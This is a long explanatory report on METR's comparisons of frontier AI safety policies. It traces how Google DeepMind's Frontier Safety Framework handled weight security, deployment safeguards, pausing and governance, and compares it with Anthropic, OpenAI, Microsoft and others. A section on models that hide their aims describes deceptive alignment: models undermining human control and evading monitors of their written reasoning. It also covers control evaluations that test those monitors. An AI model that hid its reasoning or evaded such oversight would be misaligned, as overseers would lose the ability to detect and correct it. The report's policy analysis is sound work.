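# How METR's "Common Elements" report compared Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with other AI developers' policies

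## What METR compared, and where Google DeepMind came out

In a frontier AI safety policy, a company that builds highly capable ("frontier") AI models explains how it will test them for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do if a test finds one. Google DeepMind published its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. That August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which compares extracts from the policies of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. By March 2025 the comparison covered twelve companies.

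METR's report defines components that a safety policy might have, which it calls common elements, and quotes what each company wrote about them. It doesn't score or rank the companies. Since March 2025 it has also included a table showing which policies contain which elements, and Google DeepMind and four other companies appear in every row. The significance of that result depends on where METR got its list of elements and how little a company has to write to be counted as having one.

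### METR's part in the idea

METR helped to invent the kind of document it compares. In September 2023, when it still went by the name ARC Evals, it published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a post proposing that each developer state in advance what level of AI capability its current protective measures can handle, and when going further would be too dangerous. METR wanted a good policy to cover five things:

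- limits: the observations that would show that further scaling is unsafe
- protections: the measures a developer needs in order to contain the risk
- evaluation: procedures for catching warning signs early
- response: readiness to pause if protections fall behind
- accountability: ways for outsiders to check on the developer, and a guard against rushed changes to the policy itself

In one of METR's examples, a model could walk an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer would need safeguards that stop users from getting that help, and security good enough to prevent anyone from stealing the model and removing the safeguards. It should not deploy the model, even internally, until the safeguards are in place. If its security is inadequate, it should protect the model as well as it can and build no more like it until the security is good enough.

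METR described these policies as a first step that companies could take by themselves, not as a substitute for regulation, and expected third parties to compare and criticise them. *Common Elements* is such a comparison, but METR has ties to Google DeepMind. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites METR's 2023 post and thanks METR for its expertise. METR's *Featured Research* page says that it has advised developers on such policies, and lists Google DeepMind among the companies that worked with it on pilot risk assessments and gave it access to their models. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessment work. These ties help to explain why Google DeepMind's framework and METR's list of elements have so much structure in common. They don't make the comparison suspect, since most of it is quotation that anyone can check.

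Governments promoted safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and set out what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. METR presents its elements as a more detailed version of these commitments.

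METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents that it began in February 2025, at one stage listed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. METR left two more signatories, IBM and Samsung, out of the comparison, although both had published something similar. The table therefore covers only the twelve companies that produced a policy METR could use, and it omits companies that wrote nothing rather than placing them at the bottom.

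### How the framework works

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. To set a CCL, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause harm in a risk area, then determines the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. For example, one biosecurity CCL in version 1.0 describes a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats.

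The second step is testing. Google DeepMind periodically runs what it calls early warning evaluations on its models. The pass mark is meant to flag that a model may reach a CCL before the next round of tests. When a model reaches that mark, the company draws up a response plan, which is the third step. The plan draws on two kinds of mitigation. Security mitigations protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Deployment mitigations apply to the model in use, and include training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering out misuse.

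Anthropic and OpenAI follow much the same structure under other names. Anthropic pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards", while OpenAI, in the policy that METR first compared, graded each risk from low to critical and tied its decisions to the grade. Because the policies share this structure, METR could compare them element by element.

Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times. Its *Frontier Safety* page dates version 1.0 to 17 May 2024, version 2.0 to 4 February 2025, version 3.0 to 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 to 17 April 2026. Version 1.0 covered risks from autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Version 2.0 expanded biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, dropped autonomy as a separate category, and added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Version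 3.0 added harmful manipulation.

### Four editions, three versions of the framework

METR's August 2024 edition compares three policies on eight elements and quotes version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The November 2024 edition uses Anthropic's revised policy but keeps the same eight elements and still quotes version 1.0 for Google DeepMind. METR changed more in the March 2025 edition, which covers twelve policies, uses version 2.0 and includes the first table showing which policies contain which elements. It also has nine elements, because METR split the conditions for halting development and deployment into two.

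METR's December 2025 edition uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. It also quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 alongside the companies' policies. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. By then, some of these companies were legally required to have frameworks, which had begun as voluntary documents.

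No edition of *Common Elements* covers version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. The latest edition listed in METR's *Updates*, which runs into the autumn of 2026, is dated 9 December 2025 and describes Google DeepMind's commitments as they stood in September 2025. The gap matters somewhat because, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks, merged two of its risk domains and added a section on governance.

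### The March 2025 table, row by row

These are the nine elements of the March 2025 edition, with the number of policies in which METR found each.

| Element | What METR looks for | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of capability that would pose severe risk and call for new mitigations | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from the weights | 11 |
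| Deployment mitigations | Measures that stop unauthorised use of a model's dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Commitments to stop deploying if dangerous capabilities arrive before the mitigations | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | Commitments to stop development in the same situation | 7 |
| Capability elicitation | Intentions to test models in a way that does not underestimate them | 7 |
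| Evaluation frequency | Concrete timelines for when and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Intentions to set up internal and external oversight | 10 |
| Update policy | Intentions to revise the policy periodically, and a procedure for doing so | 12 |

METR lists the companies in each row but does not add them up. This report counts them in the tally below, which is not a METR result. The tally weights all nine elements equally, which METR never proposed.

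| Company | March 2025 | Elements missing in March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 each | None | 9 each |
| Meta | 8 | Evaluation frequency | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development | 8 |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation | 7 |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation | 5 |
| xAI | 5 | Halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, accountability | 6 |
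| Cohere | 3 | Thresholds, deployment mitigations, both halting elements, elicitation, evaluation frequency | 4 |
| Nvidia | 3 | Thresholds, both halting elements, elicitation, evaluation frequency, accountability | 5 |

Google DeepMind ties with four other companies for the highest count. The companies differ most in the rows on halting development and on elicitation, each of which is missing five companies. They don't differ in the row on updates.

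Having every component on METR's list means less for Google DeepMind than for Microsoft or G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. METR drew up the original list in August 2024 from what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, so those three were bound to contain everything on it. In March 2025, METR asked whether the nine newer policies had the same components. The table does show that Google DeepMind kept every component when it rewrote its framework as version 2.0, and again in version 3.0.

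In December 2025 METR left Google DeepMind's entries unchanged, although it had replaced the extracts behind them. Only four other companies' entries changed. METR added Cohere to deployment mitigations, Nvidia to accountability and halting development, and xAI to accountability and halting deployment. For evaluation frequency, it added Meta and removed xAI, the only company to lose an entry. By then xAI had replaced its draft policy with a finished one. METR's list of policies gives no version numbers for Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, so it is hard to tell from the list whether those companies changed their text or METR interpreted it differently.

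### What a listing is worth

A company's name in a row of the table means that its policy has some text on the matter, but the table doesn't show how strong or exact that text is. The table is mainly useful when a name is missing. For example, it shows that METR found nothing in Cohere's policy about when the company would stop deploying a model.

METR's definitions require more for some elements than for others. An intention is enough for elicitation, accountability and updates, but the two halting elements require commitments, and evaluation frequency requires concrete timelines. The extracts METR quotes vary even more. In March 2025, METR listed xAI under capability thresholds based on a draft that gave the thresholds as "X%", with an example figure in brackets. Under deployment mitigations, it quotes seven criteria from Anthropic and one sentence from Nvidia about limiting how customers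 may retrain its models, yet both companies get the same entry. Google DeepMind also benefits slightly, because METR quotes the same paragraph of its framework under both halting elements, and that paragraph accounts for two of the company's nine entries.

Some entries also look like judgement calls. In August 2024 METR noted that Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, had committed not to deploy its most capable coding models before testing them for dangerous capabilities and adding mitigations. That comes close to a condition for halting deployment, yet Magic is missing from the row for such conditions in both 2025 editions. A close reading can change a count by one, so the counts are too coarse for fine distinctions between companies.

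METR's table compares the policies companies published, not whether they followed them. A company could appear in all nine rows without running the tests its own policy describes.

METR describes safety policies as protocols for keeping risks at an acceptable level, but adds in a footnote that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable. Any grade would therefore have rested on METR's own standard. METR also warns that each policy is distinct and that some differ substantially. Nvidia's and Cohere's, for instance, focus more on domain-specific risks than on catastrophic ones. On *Published company policies*, the current form of its index, METR writes that including a document "should not be considered an endorsement" of its substance, and that it hopes to encourage comparison and critique.

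Others have graded the frameworks, and their results look very different. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers' frameworks and finds commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company would do or tell whether it has kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, judges that company frameworks "have weak teeth". It counts Google DeepMind among five developers with fuller frameworks that still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

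Those low marks are compatible with METR's full rows, because a policy can address all nine subjects and be vague on each. The table shows only that Google DeepMind's framework covers every subject. To judge whether it is stronger or weaker than the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and G42, a reader has to compare the sentences METR quotes.

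## Protecting model weights and limiting misuse

Google DeepMind's framework has two kinds of mitigation, security and deployment, and security comes first. METR points out that deployment mitigations only work while the developer keeps the model weights secure.

### Version 1.0: security levels without triggers

Google DeepMind set out five levels of security in version 1.0, and METR quoted all five in August 2024:

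- Level 0: industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication.
- Level 1: limited access to the most valuable models, and a separation between models in development and models in use.
- Level 2: nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights on their own, except where the business needs it.
- Level 3: people who can reach the weights on their own must do so from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging.
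- Level 4: humans generally can't access the weights at all, and specialised hardware protects them even from well-funded attackers.

These descriptions are fairly concrete, but Google DeepMind didn't tie any of the security levels to a CCL. It said that models would not reach a CCL without "appropriate" security and left matching CCLs to levels for future work, so readers in 2024 couldn't tell when the company would adopt strong security. At the time, METR defined this element as an outline of the security "needed at different levels of AI capabilities", which version 1.0 didn't really provide. METR has since dropped the reference to capability levels from its definition.

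### Version 2.0: a security level for each capability

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced its own security levels with a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below. Google DeepMind recommends a level for each of its misuse CCLs, and METR explains in a footnote what the levels should stop.

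| CCL | What the model could do | Recommended level | What the level should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | SL2 | Most professional opportunistic attempts |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Make attacks on weakly defended organisations far cheaper | SL2 | As above |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold | SL2 | As above |
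| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |

Google DeepMind recommends SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, for none of its CCLs.

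METR left out Google DeepMind's reasons for these choices, which appear in the same table. For CBRN weapons, Google DeepMind argues that a leak could do great damage, but that the poorly resourced groups who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning is weak if the thief and the user are different people. A criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and SL2 isn't meant to stop syndicates. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind expects defences to improve as models do, so it considers the net harm from a theft too uncertain to justify the burden of tighter security on innovation. It recommends tighter security for machine learning research because whoever stole such a model could use it to build others with even more dangerous capabilities.

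SL2 isn't necessarily a lower standard than the one in version 1.0, although Google DeepMind equated even its Level 1 in that version with RAND's third level. Version 1.0 relied on RAND's 2023 interim report, whose levels may not match those in the final report.

SL2 may not require much beyond current practice either. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The speaker added that none of this is public, so the guess is only a rough indication.

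Google DeepMind presents the security levels in its table as recommendations for what "the field of frontier AI should apply", not as promises about its own models. It says its own security may often exceed these levels, but it may also adjust them, for instance if a model is no more capable than others that are already widely available and have caused no severe harm. Its adoption of the framework's protocols also "may depend on" whether other developers adopt similar ones. METR's security extract keeps the word "recommended" but omits the caveat about other developers.

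Google DeepMind also follows RAND's principles for each level rather than the concrete measures RAND lists. This is defensible, since RAND says its measures are not a complete standard, and security techniques change quickly. But outsiders have no list to check, and when Google DeepMind recommends security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", it decides for itself what counts as aligned. Version 1.0 of the framework was more concrete on this point.

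Google DeepMind words its recommendation most weakly for the most dangerous capability, full automation of AI research. It recommends SL4 for models that can do this and says that the theft of one could be catastrophic, but this is the only row of the table in which it emphasises that the recommendation "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

### How other developers describe their security

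Anthropic gives much more detail about attackers and evidence. Under what it calls its ASL-3 Security Standard, METR quotes it as having to show that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. The attackers it has in mind are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It then sets itself four criteria:

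- model the threats to its weights
- align with industry-standard security frameworks, and extend them where necessary
- plan audits, which it expects to include independent validation of its risk assessment and attacks by independent expert testers
- document how it will meet the other criteria when a partner hosts the model.

Google DeepMind has no such criteria in version 2.0, so it doesn't explain how it would show that it had reached a given level. Anthropic's list also includes organised cybercriminals and insiders, the attackers that SL3 should stop, but Google DeepMind recommends only SL2 for all its CBRN and cyber CCLs.

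Google DeepMind is more precise than Anthropic about which security level each capability requires. Its table covers five capabilities and three security levels, while METR's extract from Anthropic describes a single standard. Because the levels come from an outside organisation, readers can look up what they mean and compare them with other companies' plans.

OpenAI's extract is vaguer. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to harden its security once any risk reached "high" before mitigation, or once it forecast that one would. It did not say which attackers it meant to stop, left its own security team to assess the result, and listed steps that it "might" need, such as limiting access to a short list of people. The extract does cover algorithmic secrets, the know-how behind a model, which Google DeepMind's levels leave out because they concern only weights.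 RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting this know-how, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

Microsoft commits to protecting high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", again closer to SL3 than to SL2. Its examples include encrypting the weights and having testers imitate thieves. For critical-risk models, it admits that security practices need more work, but expects to need hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework included this measure in almost the same words, but version 2.0 left it out. At its higher levels, G42 aims to resist thieves with state support, though METR quotes no specific measures.

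xAI wrote one sentence on the subject in its draft. It intends to have security standards "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor", Grok being its model. That goal is arguably more ambitious than SL2, but xAI gives no measures and doesn't raise the standard as the model becomes more capable. Overall, Google DeepMind's wording in version 2.0 is more exact than OpenAI's or xAI's, and weaker than Anthropic's or Microsoft's on the theft of models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

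### Should one company wait for the others?

Google DeepMind explains its emphasis on the whole field in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2.0. It calls security a "collective-action problem" because one company's precautions do much less good if others don't take them. A thief who can't steal Google's model can steal a similar one from a competitor. Strict security also has drawbacks, and a company that acted alone would face them while its competitors did not.

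This argument is most convincing when several developers have equally dangerous models, and much less so for the first developer to reach a CCL. Until another developer catches up, there is no other such model to steal, so whether the capability spreads depends on the first developer's own security. Even when several such models exist, each well-protected developer means one fewer target for thieves. The argument therefore gives Google DeepMind good reason to press its competitors for better security, but does little to justify holding back on its own.

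A conditional promise could still be useful if it persuaded competitors to match it. For that to work, Google DeepMind would have to specify how many competitors must join and who decides whether they have, which version 2.0 does not do. None of the other companies sets a similar condition in the security extracts that METR quotes. Meta comes closest, limiting its strictest protections to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

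### Security in versions 3.0 and 3.1

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind deleted the warning that its adoption might depend on other companies. But security for a model that reaches a CCL is now acceptable if it meets the recommended level or if the company "otherwise" judges it adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models. Google DeepMind could therefore cite poor security across the industry to justify protecting its own models equally badly. Version 3.0 also has one cyber CCL instead of two, sets SL2 for the new harmful manipulation CCL, and gives short examples of the measures each level may include.

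Version 3.1 made a more substantial improvement by recommending "Security Level 2+" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. This level supplements SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Examples include background checks, a dedicated team for insider risk, round-the-clock incident response, and checks for tampering with training data. Google DeepMind also now aims to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft. The new level closes much of the gap with Anthropic's and Microsoft's older wording, although Google DeepMind can still use the alternative test based on similar models. The levels for machine learning research remain at SL3 and SL4, and the emphasis on the whole field still applies to SL4.

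### Deployment: from four levels to one process

Google DeepMind's rules on deployment changed in a similar way. In version 1.0, the company described four levels of mitigation, which it called illustrative. Level 0 was ordinary safety training and filtering. At Level 1, the company would add safeguards aimed at the specific dangerous capability and periodically have testers try to defeat them, a practice called red-teaming. At Level 2, it would set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be and release the model only after showing that they met it. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could access the capability, which Google DeepMind said was still an open research problem. As with security, the company didn't match these levels to CCLs.

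In version 2.0 Google DeepMind dropped the levels and set out one process for every model that reaches a misuse CCL:

1. The company develops safeguards and tests them. It also writes a safety case, an argument that others can assess, showing how it has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level.
2. An internal governance body reviews the safety case. General release goes ahead only if that body finds the case adequate.
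3. After release, the company updates the safety case through red-teaming and fresh analysis of the threats, and may update the safeguards too.

Google DeepMind derived this process from the old Level 2 and extended it to all its misuse CCLs. This improved on version 1.0, in which the company had promised only "appropriate" mitigations, without a rule for choosing between levels. But the new process dropped some useful details. Level 2 had aimed to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance, with a red team checking the safeguards before release. The new process has no such number and mentions red-teaming only after release, although it includes other tests beforehand. Level 2 had also called for some protection against misuse inside the company, such as monitoring large internal deployments.

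The review in step 2 applies only to "general availability", which Google DeepMind defines in a footnote as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. METR quotes the step but not the footnote. Under this rule, Google DeepMind could offer a preview to selected customers, or let its own staff use the model, before anyone had approved a safety case. A restricted release usually carries less risk of misuse, but the company decides which restrictions are significant.

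### What other companies must show before release

Anthropic is more exact about what it has to prove. In METR's extract, it sets seven criteria for showing that its safeguards can withstand persistent attempts at misuse:

- It has mapped the ways in which someone could misuse the system.
- It has several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses.
- Red-teaming shows that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophe.
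- It can find and fix successful attacks quickly.
- It has specified in advance what evidence would show that risk remains within the accepted range.
- It has rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and other controls that make up for the difference.
- It has documented how it will meet these criteria on partners' systems.

A safety case could cover all of this, but Google DeepMind doesn't require it to. Version 2.0 mentions only "factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse". Anthropic's criteria also leave room for judgement, since someone must decide whether a case is "compelling" or whether a fix is prompt enough. Still, an outsider could use them to identify what was missing from Anthropic's evidence, which would be much harder with Google DeepMind's process.

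OpenAI instead said it would deploy only models that it rated "medium" or below after mitigation, on a scale that it defined for each type of risk. For CBRN weapons, for example, a model is "high" if it gives meaningful help that lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat. Google DeepMind has no equivalent limit, because its governance body decides what level of risk is appropriate each time. OpenAI's limit is less strict than it looks, because OpenAI rated its own models and noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as enough mitigation. Microsoft similarly promises to keep risk at "medium" after mitigation, and lists gradual release to trusted users among its methods.

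### Models that hide their aims

The process above is meant to stop people from misusing a model. Google DeepMind treats deceptive alignment separately in version 2.0 of its framework because that danger comes from the model itself. It takes no position on how likely deceptive alignment is, and sets two CCLs based on a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight.

At the first level, the company can't rule out that a model without added safeguards would significantly undermine human control. It responds with an automated monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of such behaviour in high-stakes uses. Developers should test the monitor through red-teaming exercises called "control evaluations" and write a safety case that holds even if the model is trying to undermine them.

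A model reaches the second level when such monitoring is no longer enough. Google DeepMind has no mitigation ready for that level and describes finding one as a subject of active research. Its plan therefore works only while a model's dangerous reasoning appears in text that a monitor can read.

Even so, Google DeepMind went further here than most of its peers. METR's March 2025 list of the threats each policy covers includes deceptive alignment only for Google DeepMind. It lists the broader risk of losing control for xAI and Naver, but xAI wrote that its plans for that risk were "not yet fully developed".

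### Deployment in versions 3.0 and 3.1

Version 3.0 closed the largest gap in the review process by requiring an approved safety case before any external deployment, including restricted previews, of a model that has reached a misuse CCL. For machine learning research CCLs, it also requires one before large-scale internal deployment. The framework now lists more safeguards, such as user verification and the detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

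It also allowed safety cases to consider other companies' models. If a competitor's public model has reached the same CCL and has less effective safeguards, Google DeepMind may reason that releasing its own model adds little risk. This could be true of any single release, but if two companies reasoned this way about each other, both could justify weaker safeguards than either would accept alone.

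In version 3.0, Google DeepMind weakened the section on deceptive alignment, renaming it misalignment and calling it "illustrative only". The company no longer said that developers should prepare safety cases for this risk, only that monitoring "may be applied".

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind partly reversed this. It replaced the two misalignment levels with one "Tracked Capability Level", a new category for significant risks that arise below a CCL. When a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses. It will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable without them. The company dropped the old second level, which covered models that could evade such monitoring. It now expects misalignment to become a severe risk at its CCLs for machine learning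 research, where it requires a safety case.

Version 3.1 also lets Google DeepMind skip its full capability tests before some low-risk external releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Its governance function must first find that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL. If the model has reached one, the governance function must also have a safety case.

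## Pausing, approval and outside scrutiny

A model may become dangerous before its developer has safeguards ready, so a safety policy needs a rule for stopping and someone with the authority to apply it.

### Pausing: a duty and an option in the same row

In version 1.0 of the framework, which METR quoted in August 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a test threshold before the right mitigations were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development" or add protocols, such as more precise early warning evaluations. Either response had to ensure that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security or be deployed at a CCL without appropriate deployment mitigations.

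Google DeepMind loosened this sentence in version 2.0. If a model reaches an alert threshold (a test result that warns of an approaching CCL) and poses risks that readily available mitigations may not cover, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The company also dropped its statement of what the plan had to achieve. Under the new wording, it could decide against a hold and still comply with the framework.

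METR lists version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework under both halting elements, which it defines as commitments to stop. It concludes that the frameworks "commit to halting" when mitigations fall short, but the policies it quotes on halting development differ a good deal in how far they commit to it.

| Policy | When the rule applies | What happens to development |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | A model reaches a test threshold before mitigations are ready | The company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols |
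| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Available mitigations may not cover a flagged model's risks | The response plan "may involve" a hold |
| Microsoft | The company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | It "will pause" development and deployment |
| G42 | The company cannot achieve the necessary security level | Development "must be paused" |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | It "will stop development" |
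| OpenAI, beta version | Risk remains "critical" after mitigation | Only work that improves safety may continue |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A model needs stronger security than the company has | It "will pause training" of models at least as capable |

Microsoft has the plainest rule on pausing, although it decides for itself whether it can mitigate a risk. G42 restricts deployment if its safeguards are too weak and pauses development if its security is too weak. The security rule matches METR's explanation that a developer might stop training partly because someone could steal the more dangerous model that results.

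Meta's duty to pause is firm but rarely applies. It takes effect only if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta then pauses while it checks whether anything else would prevent the catastrophe. If it finds another barrier, it revises its threat scenarios and assesses the model again.

Anthropic's 2024 policy had the most detailed rule. If the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. In the version METR quoted in November 2024, Anthropic added that such steps "should rarely be necessary".

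Google DeepMind's caution is defensible, because an alert threshold comes before a CCL and an automatic halt there could interrupt work that was still safe. But the company could have promised to stop only if a model reached a CCL without adequate mitigations. It had already made a similar promise in the Seoul commitments, and version 2.0 is weaker than that earlier promise.

The framework is stronger on deployment than METR's extract on halting suggests. It requires a governance body to approve a safety case before general release, but METR quotes that rule under deployment mitigations instead. The rule gives solid support to METR's listing for halting deployment, while the listing for halting development depends on the words "may involve".

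### How the pause wording changed

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind removed the sentence about a hold and now describes when a model's risk is acceptable. After a model reaches a misuse Critical Capability Level (CCL), further development depends on the security of its weights, and deployment safeguards are considered only for external release.

Google DeepMind doesn't state that it would stop development when security is inadequate, though a reader can infer that it should, which would resemble G42's rule. It introduces the conditions with "for example", and it can still judge its security adequate by comparing it with the security of similar models. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind deleted "for example", so the conditions read more like requirements, but its account of how it manages risk still includes no explicit pause.

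METR nevertheless kept Google DeepMind under both halting elements in December 2025, when it compared version 3.0 of the framework. The listing for halting development can now rest only on that inference. The difference between promising to pause and saying a pause is possible may also matter legally under California's Senate Bill 53. A company that promises to pause and then continues has broken its framework, but it's hard to see how a company could break a statement that it might pause.

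Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's exception brings its policy closer to Google DeepMind's. The exception resembles the caveat about other developers that Google DeepMind included in version 2.0 and later deleted. Anthropic's willingness to pause now depends on its competitors, while Google DeepMind does not explicitly promise to pause. Outsiders can still learn more from Anthropic's wording, because it identifies a circumstance in which the company would not pause.

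It also leaves Microsoft and G42 with the firmest wording of the companies in the table that METR credits with all nine elements. They may have found it easier to promise to stop because they were further from having to keep that promise. In March 2025, METR appeared to group both with companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models.

Anthropic's reversal could suggest that Google DeepMind was more candid in 2025. If competition makes a company unlikely to stop, "may" describes its future conduct better than "will". But a firm promise is useful even if the company later abandons it, because the company has to change its policy and outsiders can see what it gave up. Google DeepMind had promised much less that it would have to withdraw in this way.

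### Who approves the response

Google DeepMind had not settled who would oversee its framework when it published version 1.0. In the extract METR chose, the company was "exploring internal policies" on alerting relevant bodies when a model met a threshold, and would explore how to involve independent third parties. This fit METR's August 2024 definition of accountability as "exploratory intentions". By March 2025, METR was looking for intentions to implement both internal and external oversight.

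Version 2.0 was a clear improvement. Google DeepMind wrote that appropriate governance bodies would review and approve the response plan, and gave three examples:

- the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, named for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities
- the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council
- the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

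METR's extract contains an error about when this approval takes place. It reads "when all thresholds are reached", but Google DeepMind's own text reads "when alert thresholds are reached", which means approval comes at the early warning stage. The error makes the framework look weaker than it is, because METR's wording would let a model pass several thresholds before anyone had to approve a plan. METR probably miscopied the word, since Google DeepMind's list of corrections to version 2.0 mentions only a faulty link.

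Even in the correct wording, the company doesn't specify who decides. It introduces the councils with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so any one of them, or possibly another body, could approve a plan. It doesn't say who sits on the councils or what happens if they disagree.

Other companies are more specific in METR's extracts. G42 has a governance board of four named officers, including its general counsel. At OpenAI, a specialist team does the research, an advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, though the board of directors can overrule it. Microsoft gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. Naming these people shows whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't make the decision independent, because they all work for or govern the company whose model they are judging.

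In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind no longer names its councils or requires anyone to approve the response plan. Instead, an "appropriate governance function" reviews the safety case before deployment. A safety case gives reviewers more to examine than a plan does, but they may not see it until a model is nearly ready for release. Version 2.0 required a decision as soon as a model reached an alert threshold.

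Version 3.1 adds a short, one-paragraph section on governance. Google DeepMind describes its internal structure there as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. It says it has clearly allocated responsibility for managing risk, but doesn't say to whom. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the section "thin" and notes that it doesn't identify who can block a deployment. Version 2.0 didn't fully answer that either, but it named the likely candidates.

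### What outsiders can learn and check

Google DeepMind's main commitment to anyone outside the company is to governments. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company wrote that it will "aim" to share information with appropriate authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", where sharing would help the development of safe AI. The information may include test results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality.

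Under this commitment, the company itself decides whether the model has reached a CCL, whether the remaining risk is material and whether telling a government would help. If it considers its mitigations adequate, the commitment doesn't apply, and a government might never learn that a model had reached a CCL. Officials might then have no chance to challenge the mitigations if the company's confidence in them was mistaken. The wording is almost the same in versions 3.0 and 3.1.

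Anthropic went further in the policy METR quoted in March 2025, promising to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model required stronger protections than the company's basic standard, ASL-2. This requirement depended on what the model could do and applied even if the stronger protections were already in place.

The policies differ more on independent checks. In its beta policy, OpenAI wrote that qualified third parties would audit its risk evaluations and mitigations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. Its advisory group would decide how often, and its leadership or board could also request an audit. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had carried out a test, but wouldn't judge whether it had drawn the right conclusion.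 OpenAI's audits would examine the findings more directly.

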